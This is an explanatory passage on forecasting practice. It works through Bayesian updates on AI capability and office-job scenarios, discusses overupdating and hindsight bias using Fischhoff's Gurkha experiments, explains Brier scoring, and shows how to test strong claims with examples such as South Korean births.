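Suppose that AI completes multiweek software projects alone by the end of 2027. A forecaster had given this a 60% chance if the capability claim in the opening table is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. She started with 80% for that claim, and Bayes' rule gives her new estimate:

(0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.48 ÷ 0.50 = 96%

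The signpost has removed most of her doubt about capability. For the loss of half the office and administrative jobs, her figures imply an 11% chance if the capability claim is true (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02) and 2% if it is false:

Before: 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 9.2%

After: 0.96 × 0.11 + 0.04 × 0.02 ≈ 10.6%

So her forecast for jobs rises by less than one and a half points. This assumes the news matters for jobs only as evidence about capability. If AI that can write large programs also made it cheaper for firms to reorganise, the rise should be larger.

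Now suppose she learns in 2029 that firms using AI without checks have cut their office staff by a fifth and not hired again. She had given this a 60% chance if half the jobs will disappear by 2035, and a 10% chance if they won't:

(0.106 × 0.6) ÷ (0.106 × 0.6 + 0.894 × 0.1) ≈ 42%

Each piece of news is six times as likely when the claim it tests is true as when that claim is false. The staffing news changes the jobs forecast far more because it is evidence about jobs.

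Forecasters often update too much. Hickman describes a question on INFER, a forecasting platform used by the US government, about whether Myanmar would hold national elections by the end of 2023. In February the ruling junta published election rules and announced tests of voting machines, and within a month the combined forecast rose from 35% to 58%. By December it was about 0%. One forecaster told Hickman that it is easy at such moments to forget how much an earlier forecast already allowed for the news. It helps to ask how likely the news would be if the event were not going to happen, because a junta can publish election rules and then hold no election.

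### Recording forecasts in advance

People who know how something turned out may think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. The best-known experiments come from a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In one, students in Jerusalem read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group of 20 students estimated the probability of four possible results. Four other groups of 20 did the same after reading that a particular result had happened, which was false for three of the groups.

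| Result | Estimate by students not told the result | Estimate by students told that this result happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran six experiments of this kind, with 24 reported outcomes. Each outcome seemed more likely to people who thought it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. They also judged the evidence differently. Students who believed the British had won thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it fairly irrelevant.

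Some of this could be reasonable, because the result of a war is evidence of how strong each side was. Fischhoff therefore asked another group to answer as they would have without knowing the result. They still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the work and one successful attempt. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore what they knew.

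Forecasts are worth recording in advance even if hindsight bias is weaker than Fischhoff found, because a forecast can also leave a condition unclear, as *AI 2027* did about government slowdowns. A useful record includes the exact question, the conditions, the probability and the main reasons. The reasons matter because a forecaster can be right by luck.

### When a strong claim is justified

A cautious forecaster can also claim too little. "AI may change office work in ways that nobody can foresee" will be true whatever happens, so it can't help anyone plan. *Hurdles of using forecasting* notes that some people expect AI to turn on humanity but have no short-term predictions they are willing to bet on. Without such predictions, nothing could refute their view until it was too late to matter.

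Kent thought "possible" was the right word for important dangers whose odds nobody could estimate. It could prompt officials to make a contingency plan. But he warned that if analysts listed too many possibilities, readers would pay less attention to the ones that mattered.

Scoring rules penalise forecasters who never commit themselves. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Someone who says 80%, and is right 80% of the time, averages 0.16:

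0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16

Some social outcomes are so tightly constrained that they deserve a probability close to 100%, even many years ahead. South Korea recorded about 640,000 births in 2000 and 230,000 in 2023, so it will almost certainly have fewer 18-year-olds in 2041 than it had in 2018.

A forecaster can test a strong claim about an outcome by supposing that the trend continues but the outcome doesn't happen, then asking what else would have to be true. In the Korean example, about 400,000 people of exactly the right age would have to move to the country. That is hard to believe, so the strong claim is justified.

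The claim that AI will end office work does badly on this test. In 2035, AI might be able to finish week-long assignments while most office workers still have jobs, either because firms use AI to produce more or because the law requires a person to approve the work. Neither would be surprising, since rising demand and payment rules have both helped radiologists keep their jobs.

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that can find flaws in banks' software, and thousands of people download it. The claim that no government will be able to withdraw the model is strong but reasonable, because it would be false only if all those people deleted or lost their copies. The claim that criminals will use the model to empty the banks is much harder to defend, because the banks could use the same model to find and repair the flaws first.

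The test of describing a world in which the claim fails can mislead people who imagine too little, as optimists about internet freedom did in the 1990s. Someone who doubts the claim is therefore better suited to describe that world.

Imagining ways a forecast could fail can also make a forecaster too unsure of it. In September 2022, Hickman listed ways in which Xi Jinping might stop being general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party by the end of the year, such as death, retirement or a coup. She put his chance of staying at 72%, when the average forecast on INFER was 94%. He stayed, and she calls her forecast a bad one. She could easily think of more ways he might go, but had trouble judging how small each chance was. Before giving up a strong claim, a forecaster should ask how likely the exceptions are, however many there seem to be.
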